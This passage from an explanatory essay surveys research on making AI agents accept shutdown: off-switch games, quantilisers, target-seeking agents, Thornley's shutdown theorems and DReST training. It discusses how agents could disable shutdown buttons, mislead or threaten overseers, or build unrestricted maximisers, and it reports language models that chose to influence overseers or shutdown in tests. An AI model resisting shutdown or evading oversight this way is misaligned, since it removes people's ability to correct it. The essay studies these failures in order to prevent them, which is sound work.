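Russell and his colleagues express the proposal as an *assistance game*. A human and a machine act in the same environment and share one utility function, but at the start only the human knows what it is. In the notation of Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, a hidden parameter θ stands for what the human wants. At each step t, the human takes an action aₜᴴ and the machine takes an action aₜᴿ in the current state sₜ. Both receive the same reward R, which depends on θ. They try to maximise

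J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

where E is the average over everything uncertain and γ is the discount. The human can choose her actions in the light of θ, while the machine has only the history to go on. It begins with a probability for each value of θ, called its prior, and updates these probabilities as it watches her.

In the garden, θ records whether the owner loves the tree. Suppose half of the owners who love a tree would hang a swing from it, but only a tenth of other owners would. If the robot sees the owner hang a swing, the probability that she loves the tree rises from 30% to 68%. Felling the tree then has an expected utility of about −10.5, so the robot leaves it standing.

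The owner may also act differently because the robot is watching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies games in which several actions serve the owner's task equally well but one makes her goal obvious. If she picks that action and the robot understands why, it can learn her goal in a single step, and the rest of the game becomes easy to solve exactly.

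The machine in an assistance game is still an expected-utility maximiser. Its objective is always to do well by the owner's utility function, and only its beliefs about that function change. A correction from the owner is therefore evidence about how to achieve that objective, whereas a machine with a fixed goal may treat the same correction as an obstacle.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) applied this idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game*. Their robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a utility of 0.

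Let U be the action's utility to the human. A rational human who knows U allows the action if U is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. Acting at once yields U, and switching off yields 0. Whatever U turns out to be, the larger of U and 0 is at least as good as either, and so the same holds on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. For the apple tree:

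| | Owner wants light (70%) | Owner loves the tree (30%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell the tree at once | +10 | −20 | 1 |
| Propose it and wait | +10 | 0 | 7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot gains 6 by waiting, which is the expected harm it avoids (0.3 × 20). It doesn't need a built-in tendency to obey or a special rule about switches to make it wait.

The argument depends on the human's decision carrying information about U. If lightning were equally likely to hit the switch whether or not the owner loved the tree, the robot would have no reason to leave the switch exposed. Felling the tree would have an expected utility of 1, and leaving the switch exposed would only risk losing that.

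### When the human makes mistakes

Real people sometimes press the wrong button. Suppose the owner errs with probability e, whichever way she feels about the tree. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 20 = 7 − 13e

This beats acting at once as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46%, so the robot would defer even to an owner who was only a little better than a coin toss.

That tolerance shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that she wants the light, it stops deferring once her error rate exceeds about 2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes the right result. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off, since the car knows roughly what it should do and the child does not.

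In the model, an adult makes mistakes less often when more is at stake. A moderately careless owner might have a 27% chance of wrongly saving the tree and a 12% chance of wrongly condemning it. Waiting would then be worth about 4.4, still much more than acting at once.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot as uncertain as possible, so that it always asks, makes it less useful because it ignores good evidence about what people want. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. Asking also takes up people's time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) includes a version of the game in which consulting the human lowers her utility. With a perfectly reliable owner, the gardening robot should ask only if the interruption lowers her utility by less than 6. A question about an apple tree easily meets that condition, but a robot that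 trims a thousand twigs a day will mostly have to decide for itself.

The switch is also the robot's only source of information in this game, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the robot could read the owner's diary, which reveals her feelings about the tree without error. Disabling the switch, reading the diary and then deciding would be worth 7, while waiting for her would be worth 7 − 13e. If she made any mistakes, the robot would prefer reading the diary to waiting for her, unless it also gave weight to her wish for privacy and control.

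### A mistaken prior

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the result holds only if the programmers set up the robot's uncertainty correctly. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. One time in ten, however, a programmer has written a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

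The faulty robot is uncertain what the human wants, but it prefers the risky action under every possibility it considers. No instruction can change its choice, because it assigns zero probability to the true situation, in which the action is a disaster. The robot causes the loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which is enough to make the human lose on average. Adding a shutdown button does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it.

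Carey then hard-codes the robot to obey the button. The human can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else, for an average gain of 0.9. But the faulty robot will take a route that avoids the button if it can find one. Carey concludes that designers should look for shutdown mechanisms that depend on one small, verified piece of code rather than on the entire prior and reward function being right.

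A defender of assistance games could add the possibility of a sign error to the robot's prior. The robot would then treat a shutdown order as evidence that its programmers had made that mistake. This works for every error the designers think of, but Carey replies that they would have to cover everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is computationally hopeless.

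The philosopher Sven Neth (2025) shows in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that even a small chance of human error can lead a confident robot to act without asking. A digital assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. He thinks its utility to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answers are perfectly reliable, asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because there is a 90% chance that the hotel is good for her, and its average utility is then 45. Once the chance of a misleading answer rises above about 1.2%, Rob should book without asking. Alice might mislead him because of a bad phone line, or because she is deceiving herself about what she can afford.

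Rob stops asking so soon because he thinks asking prevents very little harm. A robot that recognises a serious danger will defer to a much less reliable owner. If the gardening robot is 99% sure that felling is worth +10, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is worth −900, it will defer until the owner's error rate reaches about 48%. High stakes therefore make the robot more likely to ask, but only if its prior includes them.

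Neth's argument also centres on that proviso. If Rob's prior is reasonable, he is right to ignore Alice when she is probably mistaken. But the off-switch result was attractive because designers would not need to write down human values correctly, and Neth thinks a correct prior over those values is presumably just as hard to write down. Suppose the gardening robot is 99% sure when the evidence justifies only 70%, and the owner errs 3% of the time. The robot fells the tree without asking, which has a true expected utility of 1, compared with 6.6 for asking.

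### Doubts about the decision theory

Neth's other objection is that an agent can sometimes rationally refuse free information. The off-switch result resembles the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off on average. Good assumed that the agent is certain to update its probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should allow for some chance of getting it wrong, and Neth argues that this can make refusal rational. Refusal can also be rational for an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, because the evidence might mislead it.

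An agent that always welcomes information won't necessarily defer to the person who provides it. If Rob expects 2% of Alice's answers to be misleading, he is willing to hear her answer as long as he can ignore it, but he will book the hotel whatever she says.

Neth accepts that AI agents might still defer nearly all the time. But he argues that a single exception could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible, and that misleading signals are too common for anyone to assume exceptions will be rare. This seems a fair objection to calling the design "provably beneficial", but it is less damaging to the weaker claim that uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer. Neth says his arguments are compatible with the broad idea of teaching machines what we want as we go along.

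### When the machine knows things that people don't

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption and find that the robot can have a reason to avoid the switch even when the human is perfectly rational and the prior is correct.

In one of their examples, an AI assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

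| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Running legacy code carries a small risk but is beneficial on average. The user also knows that any code she is asked about is modern.

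The assistant can fix this by telling her which code it has. She can then avoid both bad combinations, and the average rises to 2 with the assistant always deferring. Garber and colleagues prove in general that always deferring can be optimal if the AI can communicate everything it has observed. If it can send only a limited number of messages, however, allowing one more can make it defer less. Giving the human more information can have the same effect. Limited messages are the more realistic case, because a system that reads millions of documents cannot tell its user everything it knows.

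Garber and colleagues argue that a user may still have reason to object to an assistant that does what is best for her on average, because the payoffs may leave out part of what she cares about. She may, for example, want a say before anyone runs code on her computer, even if that lowers her average payoff by 0.75. Designers can add this preference to the payoffs if they think of it.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) questions whether there is a complete set of payoffs to find. If the philosopher Isaiah Berlin was right that some human values cannot be measured against each other, no true utility function exists for the machine to learn. An assistance game can represent doubt about which utility function a person has, but it assumes that she has one, which applies the completeness axiom to the human. The tree's owner might have no settled view until the robot asks, and the way it asks might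 help to form one. Russell lists changing preferences among the open problems, along with the danger that a machine will change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. He also leaves open how a machine should weigh the interests of different people.

### Attempts to build assistants this way

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in tiny environments with around ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues studied a much larger one, in a version of the game Minecraft where an AI helps a player build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of about 10⁴⁰⁰. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and reduced its reward. Their system, AssistanceZero, learns to predict both the plan and the player's next action, then searches ahead as a chess program does.

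With a simulated player, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3%. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. When a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often worked out the mistake and removed the others.

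The assistant also needed a good model of the player. Models that assumed people build almost optimally did badly at predicting real behaviour, and the best ones combined planning with imitation of recorded players. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own contributions, which made training a little easier. They warn that such an assistant could have a reason to stop the human from acting so that it could do the work itself.

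*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to language models. Its assistant lists several things a user might mean, gives each a weight, and simulates the answers to a possible question. It asks the question only if it expects the answer to improve its action by enough to outweigh a penalty for asking. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, the assistant satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The users were also language models, and the assistant looked only one step ahead.

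There has also been theoretical progress. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant to learn near-optimal behaviour over repeated games, even if they start without a common language. This weakens the computational objection to assistance games. The objection about shutdown is as strong as before, because the Minecraft and cooking experiments measured how helpful the assistants were and didn't include an off switch that the assistants could disable.

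### Quantilisers

A second group of proposals would make a mistaken goal less dangerous by limiting how hard the agent pursues it. The simplest version is *satisficing*, in which the agent accepts any option that is good enough. An agent told to earn at least £1,000 can stop looking once it finds a plan that should earn that much. But a plan to take over the bank also meets the requirement, and the rule doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent chooses.

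The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a more careful rule, called a *quantiliser*. It starts from a base distribution P, which gives the probability that some trusted source, such as a competent human employee, would take each action. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities under P. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal definition that covers ties at the cut-off. For example, a quantiliser with q of about 1% could draw 1,000 plans from a model of human employees, score them, and carry out one of the best ten at random.

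The rule limits harm even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. The actions in the top fraction q have a total probability of q under P, so the quantiliser has to multiply their probabilities by 1/q to make them add up to 1. All other actions get probability 0. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantiliser takes action a, then for every action

Q(a) ≤ P(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

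Σₐ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σₐ P(a) c(a)

A quantiliser's expected harm is thus at most 1/q times that of the trusted source. If the trusted source is an employee with a one-in-a-million chance of choosing a disastrous plan, a quantiliser with q = 1% has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of choosing one. A maximiser would certainly choose a disastrous plan if its faulty utility function scored that plan highest.

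The cap also limits how often a quantiliser picks brilliant plans. Suppose the employee's plans are spread evenly between 0 and 100 in value and average 50. The 1% quantiliser averages 99.5. If there is also a one-in-a-million plan worth 10,000, the quantiliser picks it only once in 10,000 tries, so the plan adds about one point to the average. A maximiser would get the full 10,000. Quantilisers are therefore best suited to work that people already do fairly well, and poorly suited to problems that people hardly ever solve.

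The guarantee weakens when a quantiliser makes a series of choices. Suppose a disaster requires three separate steps, and the employee would take each with a probability of 1%, so the chance of all three is one in a million. A quantiliser with q = 10% that chooses each step separately may raise each probability to 10%, and the combined chance to one in 1,000. Designers can avoid this by having the quantiliser choose a whole plan at once, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

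The guarantee also depends on how safe the base distribution is. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) argues that many kinds of decision-maker tend to seek power, including quantilisers that start from a uniform distribution, in which every option is equally likely. If most options involve gaining power, a uniform choice is already dangerous, and a limit of 1/q times its risk gives no protection. A quantiliser's safety comes from staying close to behaviour that people have reason to trust, and randomness adds little without that.

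### Agents that aim for a target

The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and colleagues want to avoid maximising altogether. Their *aspiration-based* agents try to make the expected value of some quantity equal a target, or fall within a target range. Unlike a satisficer, such an agent can fail by overshooting its target as well as by falling short of it.

Suppose the target is to deliver 50 tonnes of firewood. The agent first works out the lowest and highest expected deliveries it could achieve, to check that 50 lies between them. It then picks two actions, one with a target of 50 or less and one with a target of 50 or more. If these targets are 40 and 70, it chooses the first action with probability two-thirds and the second with probability one-third, so that the targets average 50.

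After the first action, the agent has to set a target for the next step. Suppose good and bad weather are equally likely. In good weather it could deliver from 20 to 80 tonnes, and in bad weather from 0 to 40. The average range is 10 to 60, and its target of 40 lies 60% of the way up. The agent therefore aims 60% of the way up the range it faces, which means 56 tonnes in good weather and 24 in bad, for the required average of 40. Heitzig and colleagues prove that this procedure meets any achievable target in expectation, provided that the agent's world model is correct.

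As with the drone's cap on risk, no utility function over deliveries can represent this goal, because a lottery between 40 and 70 tonnes, with the right probabilities, meets the target even though delivering either amount for certain would miss it.

An agent that meets its target only on average can still be unsafe. If it had to restore the world's average temperature, it could toss a suitably weighted coin between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Targets are useful because many policies usually meet them, so designers can add further criteria for choosing among those policies. Finding good criteria has been difficult. Heitzig and colleagues tried two simple measures of how extreme an action is, in an example where an agent must collect 14 apples in a week and can pick at most six a day. One measure led the agent to pick the maximum on the first two days, and the other led it to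 put off the work for four days and then rush. They are now studying measures that look further ahead.

An agent with a target of 50 tonnes gives up any benefit from delivering 80. The loss is small when people know how much is enough, as with firewood, but there is no obvious number of lives saved at which a hospital should stop. Heitzig and colleagues also require programmers to write the decision procedure by hand and keep it separate from the world model. This rules out systems in which one large neural network both models the world and chooses the actions.

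### Could a limited agent produce an unlimited one?

An agent that limits its own effort may still allow unlimited effort by something else. A satisficer that has to earn at least £1,000 could write a program that earns as much money as possible and leave it running, because that program will very probably earn £1,000. Heitzig and colleagues recognise that their own agents would need an additional rule against causing others to maximise, but have not yet developed one.

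The target may offer some protection, since a program that earned as much as possible would overshoot. But the agent could instead build a full maximiser with the modest-sounding goal of minimising the distance from the target. It might never stop weighing the firewood, guarding it and acquiring better scales, because each measure would make a miss slightly less likely.

A quantiliser has a better defence, because its bound covers every action, including building a maximiser. If the trusted employee would build one with a probability of one in a million, the 1% quantiliser does so with a probability of at most one in 10,000. The bound gives less protection if the employee is a software engineer who writes optimisation programs every week.

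An uncertain assistant, by contrast, is a full maximiser from the beginning. It defers to people because it is unsure of their utility function, so it has less reason to ask them as it learns more about them. This may do no harm if it learns the function correctly, but if its prior excluded that function, it can become just as sure of a wrong one.

Developers might also remove the limits. Lowering q from 1% to 0.01% would make a quantiliser perform better on most days but raise the bound on its risk a hundredfold. Competition could push firms to do this, especially if nothing had gone wrong yet.

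## The case for agents with incomplete preferences

The robot in the off-switch game may lose its reason to defer if its prior is badly wrong. Other researchers want a safeguard that would hold even if the machine had learned a bad goal. They propose designing the machine's preferences to violate one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, usually completeness.

### Thornley's shutdown theorems

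In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He considers an agent with three options. It can leave the button alone, with, say, a 30% chance that someone presses it. It can also try to prevent a press, lowering the chance to perhaps 10%, or try to cause one, raising the chance to 80%.

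His First Theorem covers any agent that meets six conditions. Its preference between two options stays the same whatever other options are available. It thinks at least one step ahead. It doesn't mind tampering with the button in itself and cares only about the consequences. It doesn't care how probability is divided between two outcomes that it likes equally. Its preferences are transitive. If it prefers one outcome to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one.

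Such an agent reliably acts on any preference it has about the button. If it would rather keep running, cutting the chance of a press from 30% to 10% makes the outcome it prefers more likely, so it interferes. If it would rather shut down, it tries to get the button pressed. This rules out every agent except those with no preference either way.

The Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will rarely be in that position if its preferences are complete. An agent with complete preferences that prefers neither of two options must be exactly indifferent, so the slightest improvement to one of them makes the agent prefer it. Thornley imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts, and which might discover from zero to five of them whether it is shut down early or late. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the shutdown time is the same. There are 36 ways to pair an early-shutdown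 outcome with a late-shutdown one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them. In the other 30 it prefers one of the two, which often gives it a reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

The Third Theorem concerns how much the agent will give up to interfere. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, which doesn't require much patience. Suppose also that it considers a day of discovering nothing no better or worse than a day switched off. It will then give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown overnight. Designers could make it less patient, but an agent that cares little about tomorrow can't do much useful work.

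### Which condition to give up

To be sure that an agent won't interfere with its shutdown button, designers have to make the agent violate at least one of the conditions. Most of the conditions would be bad to violate. For example, an agent that can't think one step ahead would be useless. Indifference methods correct the utility function so that the agent gains nothing whether or not the button is pressed. They violate the condition that an agent's preferences don't depend on which other options are available.

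Thornley doubts that the obvious alternative, training the agent to dislike tampering, can give real assurance. Trainers can penalise an agent for blocking the way to the button, but a capable agent could also mislead people, threaten them, build a decoy button or get another agent to do the blocking. It might learn to avoid particular tricks without acquiring a general aversion to tampering. Even an agent with a general aversion might still tamper if it found an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goal. Thornley doesn't single out a best approach in the paper, but mentions that he is exploring the idea of giving up completeness.

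The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks the theorems leave out a more ordinary solution. His dog picks up something foul on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog prefers eating it to not eating it, but once asked to drop it, he prefers to drop it. The First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to do anything. A request can change the agent's beliefs, as it does in an assistance game. An agent that cares about human wishes may also rank disobeying a request below obeying it. Thorstad concludes that the theorem does not show it is hard to build an agent that stops when people warn it of a catastrophe.

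He is right that the theorem alone doesn't show this. But his first suggestion works only if the agent's prior is sound. His second requires the agent to have learned to care about human wishes, and Thornley wants a safeguard in case that learning goes wrong.

### Preferences only between histories of the same length

An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent. Someone who has no preference between a week in Rome and a week in Norway may still have none after the hotel in Rome offers free breakfast. An indifferent person would now choose Rome, but this person has a gap in their preferences, which a small improvement to one option need not close.

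In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes putting gaps between histories of different lengths, where the length is the time before shutdown. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", and trajectories are his term for histories. The fact-finder should prefer five facts to four if both histories end at noon or both end in the evening. It should have no preference between a history that ends at noon and one that ends in the evening, even if the longer one contains five hundred more facts.

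Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would reliably choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. So if the fact-finder could choose exactly when it was shut down, it would pick a time at random and then discover as many facts as it could before then.

Random choice would be alarming if the options were to resist shutdown or allow it. Thornley answers that a competent agent never gets to choose exactly how long it will run before shutdown. Whatever it does, it should assign some probability to both an early shutdown and a late one, because if it gave any length zero probability, Bayes' rule could never raise that probability, whatever the evidence. Its options are therefore gambles over the same set of lengths with different odds, and it can have preferences among those gambles.

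He then adds a further condition, that an agent with no preference among several outcomes won't pay to change their odds. In his example, an ice-cream shop picks your flavour by spinning a wheel. If you have no preference among the flavours, you won't slip the server a dollar to bias the wheel. Thornley expects ordinary training to encourage the same behaviour. If a robot's owner doesn't care which of two identical cups of coffee it brings, trainers will discourage it from spending her money on a bribe to get the right-hand cup.

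An agent with preference gaps between different run lengths will likewise not give anything up to make one length more likely. Thornley calls this property *neutrality*. The table shows how it works for a fact-finder that will probably run only until noon.

| | Facts if shutdown comes at noon | Facts if it comes in the evening | Chance of running until evening | Expected facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
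| Search carelessly | 4 | 8 | 10% | 4.4 |
| Search carefully | 6 | 12 | 10% | 6.6 |
| Disable the button, then search carefully | 5 | 11 | 90% | 10.4 |

An agent that maximises expected facts disables the button, because the better chance of a long day outweighs the one fact that disabling it costs. A neutral agent gives no weight to that better chance, because it compares the options separately for each shutdown time. Careful search finds more facts than careless search at both times, so the agent does the job well. Careful search also finds one more fact than disabling the button does, whenever shutdown comes, so the agent doesn't disable it.

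This comparison doesn't settle every choice. Suppose the agent could begin by building an index, which would leave it with 3 facts at noon but 20 by the evening. The index is worse than careful search at noon and better by the evening. Under some further conditions, Thornley derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+, in which the agent adds up the utilities for the different lengths without weighting them by how likely each length is. If each fact counts equally, the index scores 23 and careful search scores 18, so the agent builds the index.

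It therefore plans ahead much as a person might if they were certain that nothing could change the date of their death. But it also prepares for an evening that will probably never come, since the index yields only 4.7 facts on average. Designers could give more weight to facts in short histories to reflect the likely odds, but those weights would be wrong whenever the odds changed.

Thornley's proof that neutral agents never resist shutdown also assumes that resisting uses up resources. If disabling the button freed some memory and sped up the search, changing the last row of the table to 7 and 13, a neutral agent would disable it. The assumption is usually reasonable, since resistance tends to take time and computing power, but designers would have to watch for exceptions.

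### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, used a reward function called DReST, short for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". The agent plays the same small game many times in a row and cannot remember the earlier rounds. In round i, collecting a coin of value c earns it

r = λᵈ × c/m, where d = a − (i − 1)/k

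Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, and a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same game length. k is the number of lengths to choose from, and m is the largest total value of coins the agent could collect in a game of the chosen length. Dividing by m removes the advantage of a long game with more coins.

The factor λᵈ penalises repetition. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent, choosing between a short and a long game, chose the short one in each of the first four rounds. In the fifth round, d is 2 for the short game and −2 for the long one, so the agent's reward is multiplied by 0.81 if it plays short again and by about 1.23 if it switches. An agent that remembered earlier rounds could alternate. Thornley and colleagues proved that the best policy for an agent without memory is to choose each length with equal probability and collect as much as it can in whichever game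 it plays.

The games take place on small grids. One ends after two moves unless the agent steps on a button that delays the end by one move. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 in the short game and a coin worth 4 in the long one. A perfectly trained agent presses the button half the time and always takes the most valuable coin available for the length it has chosen.

The researchers score neutrality by the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and always choosing the same length scores 0. They score usefulness by the average share the agent collects of the coin value available at the length it chose.

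The first experiments trained simple agents on a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 variants of designs the networks had never seen. With each of two standard learning algorithms, the DReST agents scored 0.74 for usefulness, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for agents trained on an ordinary coin reward. The DReST agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, while the ordinary agents scored zero. The researchers had not expected DReST to improve usefulness. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so the researchers suspect that random choice kept the DReST agents from memorising those grids.

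They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the game. In a further test of 100 prompts, the model could influence a human overseer, which would raise its expected reward but reduce oversight. A model trained on the ordinary reward chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time, and the DReST model did so 47% of the time. That is a large drop, but a model that had only become more random might also have ended up near 50%.

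A June 2026 post about the project, also titled *Towards shutdownable agents* and published on the forum LessWrong, reports a better test with two larger models. The researchers trained the models on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts in which each option's outcome was certain, then tested them on 500 prompts with uncertain outcomes, structured like the choice about the fact-finder's button. In these 500 prompts, choosing to influence shutdown always raised the expected score but lowered the score for each possible shutdown time.

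| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after DReST | Prompts on which this was the most probable answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62, 0.30 | 59%, 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42, 0.23 | 53%, 0% |

Both models moved away from 0.5 or past it, so extra randomness can't explain the change. Qwen also behaved roughly as the theory predicts in three control tests. For instance, it favoured influencing shutdown when this improved the score for every shutdown time, and was close to undecided when influencing shutdown carried no penalty. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so was better for every shutdown time. It may have partly learned to leave shutdown alone, which is safer but isn't the same as neutrality.

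A neutral agent should never give anything up to influence its shutdown, so an average probability of 0.30 is still far too high. A model that resisted with that probability on each of ten independent occasions would have a 97% chance of resisting at least once. Developers could almost eliminate this resistance by always taking the model's most probable answer, but that would also remove the random choice between trajectory lengths that DReST trains.

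The experiments have moved beyond single grids, but they still use small models and short questions that spell out the options. The researchers plan to train agents that operate computers, websites and command lines. An agent doing a long job of this kind would have to work out for itself which of its actions affect when people shut it down.

### Whether the gaps last

Ordinary rewards work against neutrality. Every grid agent that Cullen and colleagues trained on the ordinary reward ended up choosing one length almost every time. Further training a neutral agent on long tasks, with reward only for finishing them, might therefore remove the gaps in its preferences. The published experiments did not test this.

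Thornley expects neutrality to be easier to instil than good values. Trainers can easily see how long a history lasted, so they can reward the right behaviour accurately. The rule is also simple enough that an agent may well carry it over to new situations. Cullen and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for future experiments to test. They acknowledge that if robust neutrality proves as hard to train as good values, it will be a poor safeguard against bad values.

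An agent might also have its own reasons to fill the gaps in its preferences if other agents could exploit them, though Thornley thinks it can protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it. A neutral agent might still create other agents that are not neutral. One of the researchers concedes in the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents* that neutrality does not rule this out if those agents would be useful no matter when shutdown came. But he points out that exact copies would be neutral too. He adds that a neutral agent would not give up anything to hide what it was doing in order to delay shutdown, so people would have a good chance of noticing.

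### What neutrality costs

Thorstad argues that neutral agents have a high "safety tax", meaning that they lose a lot of performance in return for safety. He describes a two-move game that a button extends by three moves. A neutral agent chooses the long game only half the time, even if the long game contains a thousand times as many coins. The usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss because it compares the agent only with others that chose the same length. Taking the one coin in a short game scores as well as taking a thousand in a long one. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of coins collected would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness.

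Thorstad compares the agent to a man who decides not to pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he would rather have kept the money. The man's reasoning fails because paying affects whether he goes to jail. Thornley had already discussed a similar case, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car. You should pay, because you would rather lose $10 than find your windscreen smashed. The neutral agent has no corresponding preference for a long day over a short one, so it isn't making the same mistake. This is a good defence of the agent's rationality, but it doesn't help an owner who does prefer the long day and wanted the thousand coins.

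The coin toss may matter less outside such games, because a competent agent there is choosing between gambles, and neutrality often gives it a definite answer. A more persistent problem is that the agent won't give anything up to run for longer, even when everyone wants it to. If "disable the button" in the fact-finder's table were replaced with "repair the battery", and a flat battery counted as a shutdown, the figures would stay the same and the neutral agent would let the battery run down. Its owner could solve this by making a sound battery one of its goals, worth more than the fact it loses during the repair. But she would also have to anticipate every other kind of upkeep, and make sure that none of these goals also rewarded the agent for protecting itself from her.

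### A layer that no task can outweigh

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a shutdown instruction to the assistance game. If the human's preferences about the instruction and the task are independent, the robot's utility is the sum of one number for how it responds to the instruction and another for the task. Suppose obeying an order to shut down is worth 100. The robot obeys if finishing the task is worth 5, but evades the order if finishing is worth 1,000. Even if obedience were worth a million, the robot would still disobey when the task was worth more. The value of shutting down also has to depend on what the human has said, since she wants the robot to keep running unless she tells it to stop.

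They propose a *lexicographic* utility, which is a list of numbers that the agent compares in order, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then their second. If the first number stands for obedience and the second for the task, then (1, 0) beats (0, 1,000,000). The task matters only when the options are tied on obedience. Such preferences are called *non-Archimedean*, because no amount of the lesser good adds up to one unit of the greater. Benavoli and colleagues suggest that a language model could similarly rank its developer's standing instructions above any user request.

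A ranking like this can be complete, but it violates the continuity axiom. A robot that followed it might refuse ordinary tasks because of tiny risks, as one with Asimov's absolute priorities would. Designers could have the robot treat tiny differences in risk as ties, but those ties might be intransitive, like the delivery robot's.

The upper layer also has to cover more than obedience. If the robot scores equally well on that layer whether it obeys an order or never receives one, it can score higher on the lower layer by stopping the order from being sent. The designers would have to penalise such interference in the upper layer too, which means defining it, and Thornley thinks that is hard to do in general.

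Benavoli and colleagues also want to allow for incomplete preferences, but in humans rather than in the agent. Companies commonly train language models by showing people two answers and asking which is better. Someone who finds the answers impossible to compare still has to pick one, and may pick the other next week. A system that assumes complete preferences will treat the inconsistency as a mistake. In the off-switch game, human mistakes give a robot its reason not to defer, so forcing people to choose could make it less likely to accept their supervision. Letting people say that they can't compare the answers would avoid this problem.

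### Eckersley's argument from ethics

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Peter Eckersley rejects single exact objectives for a reason unrelated to shutdown. He is concerned with systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as autonomous weapons or software that allocates doctors' time. Philosophers have proved that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy all of certain moral principles that most people find compelling, so any system with an exact utility function over populations must violate at least one of them.

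The simplest theorem he discusses, due to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four principles. Suppose a million people have excellent lives, at a welfare level of 100, and a life at level 3 or 4 is barely worth living.

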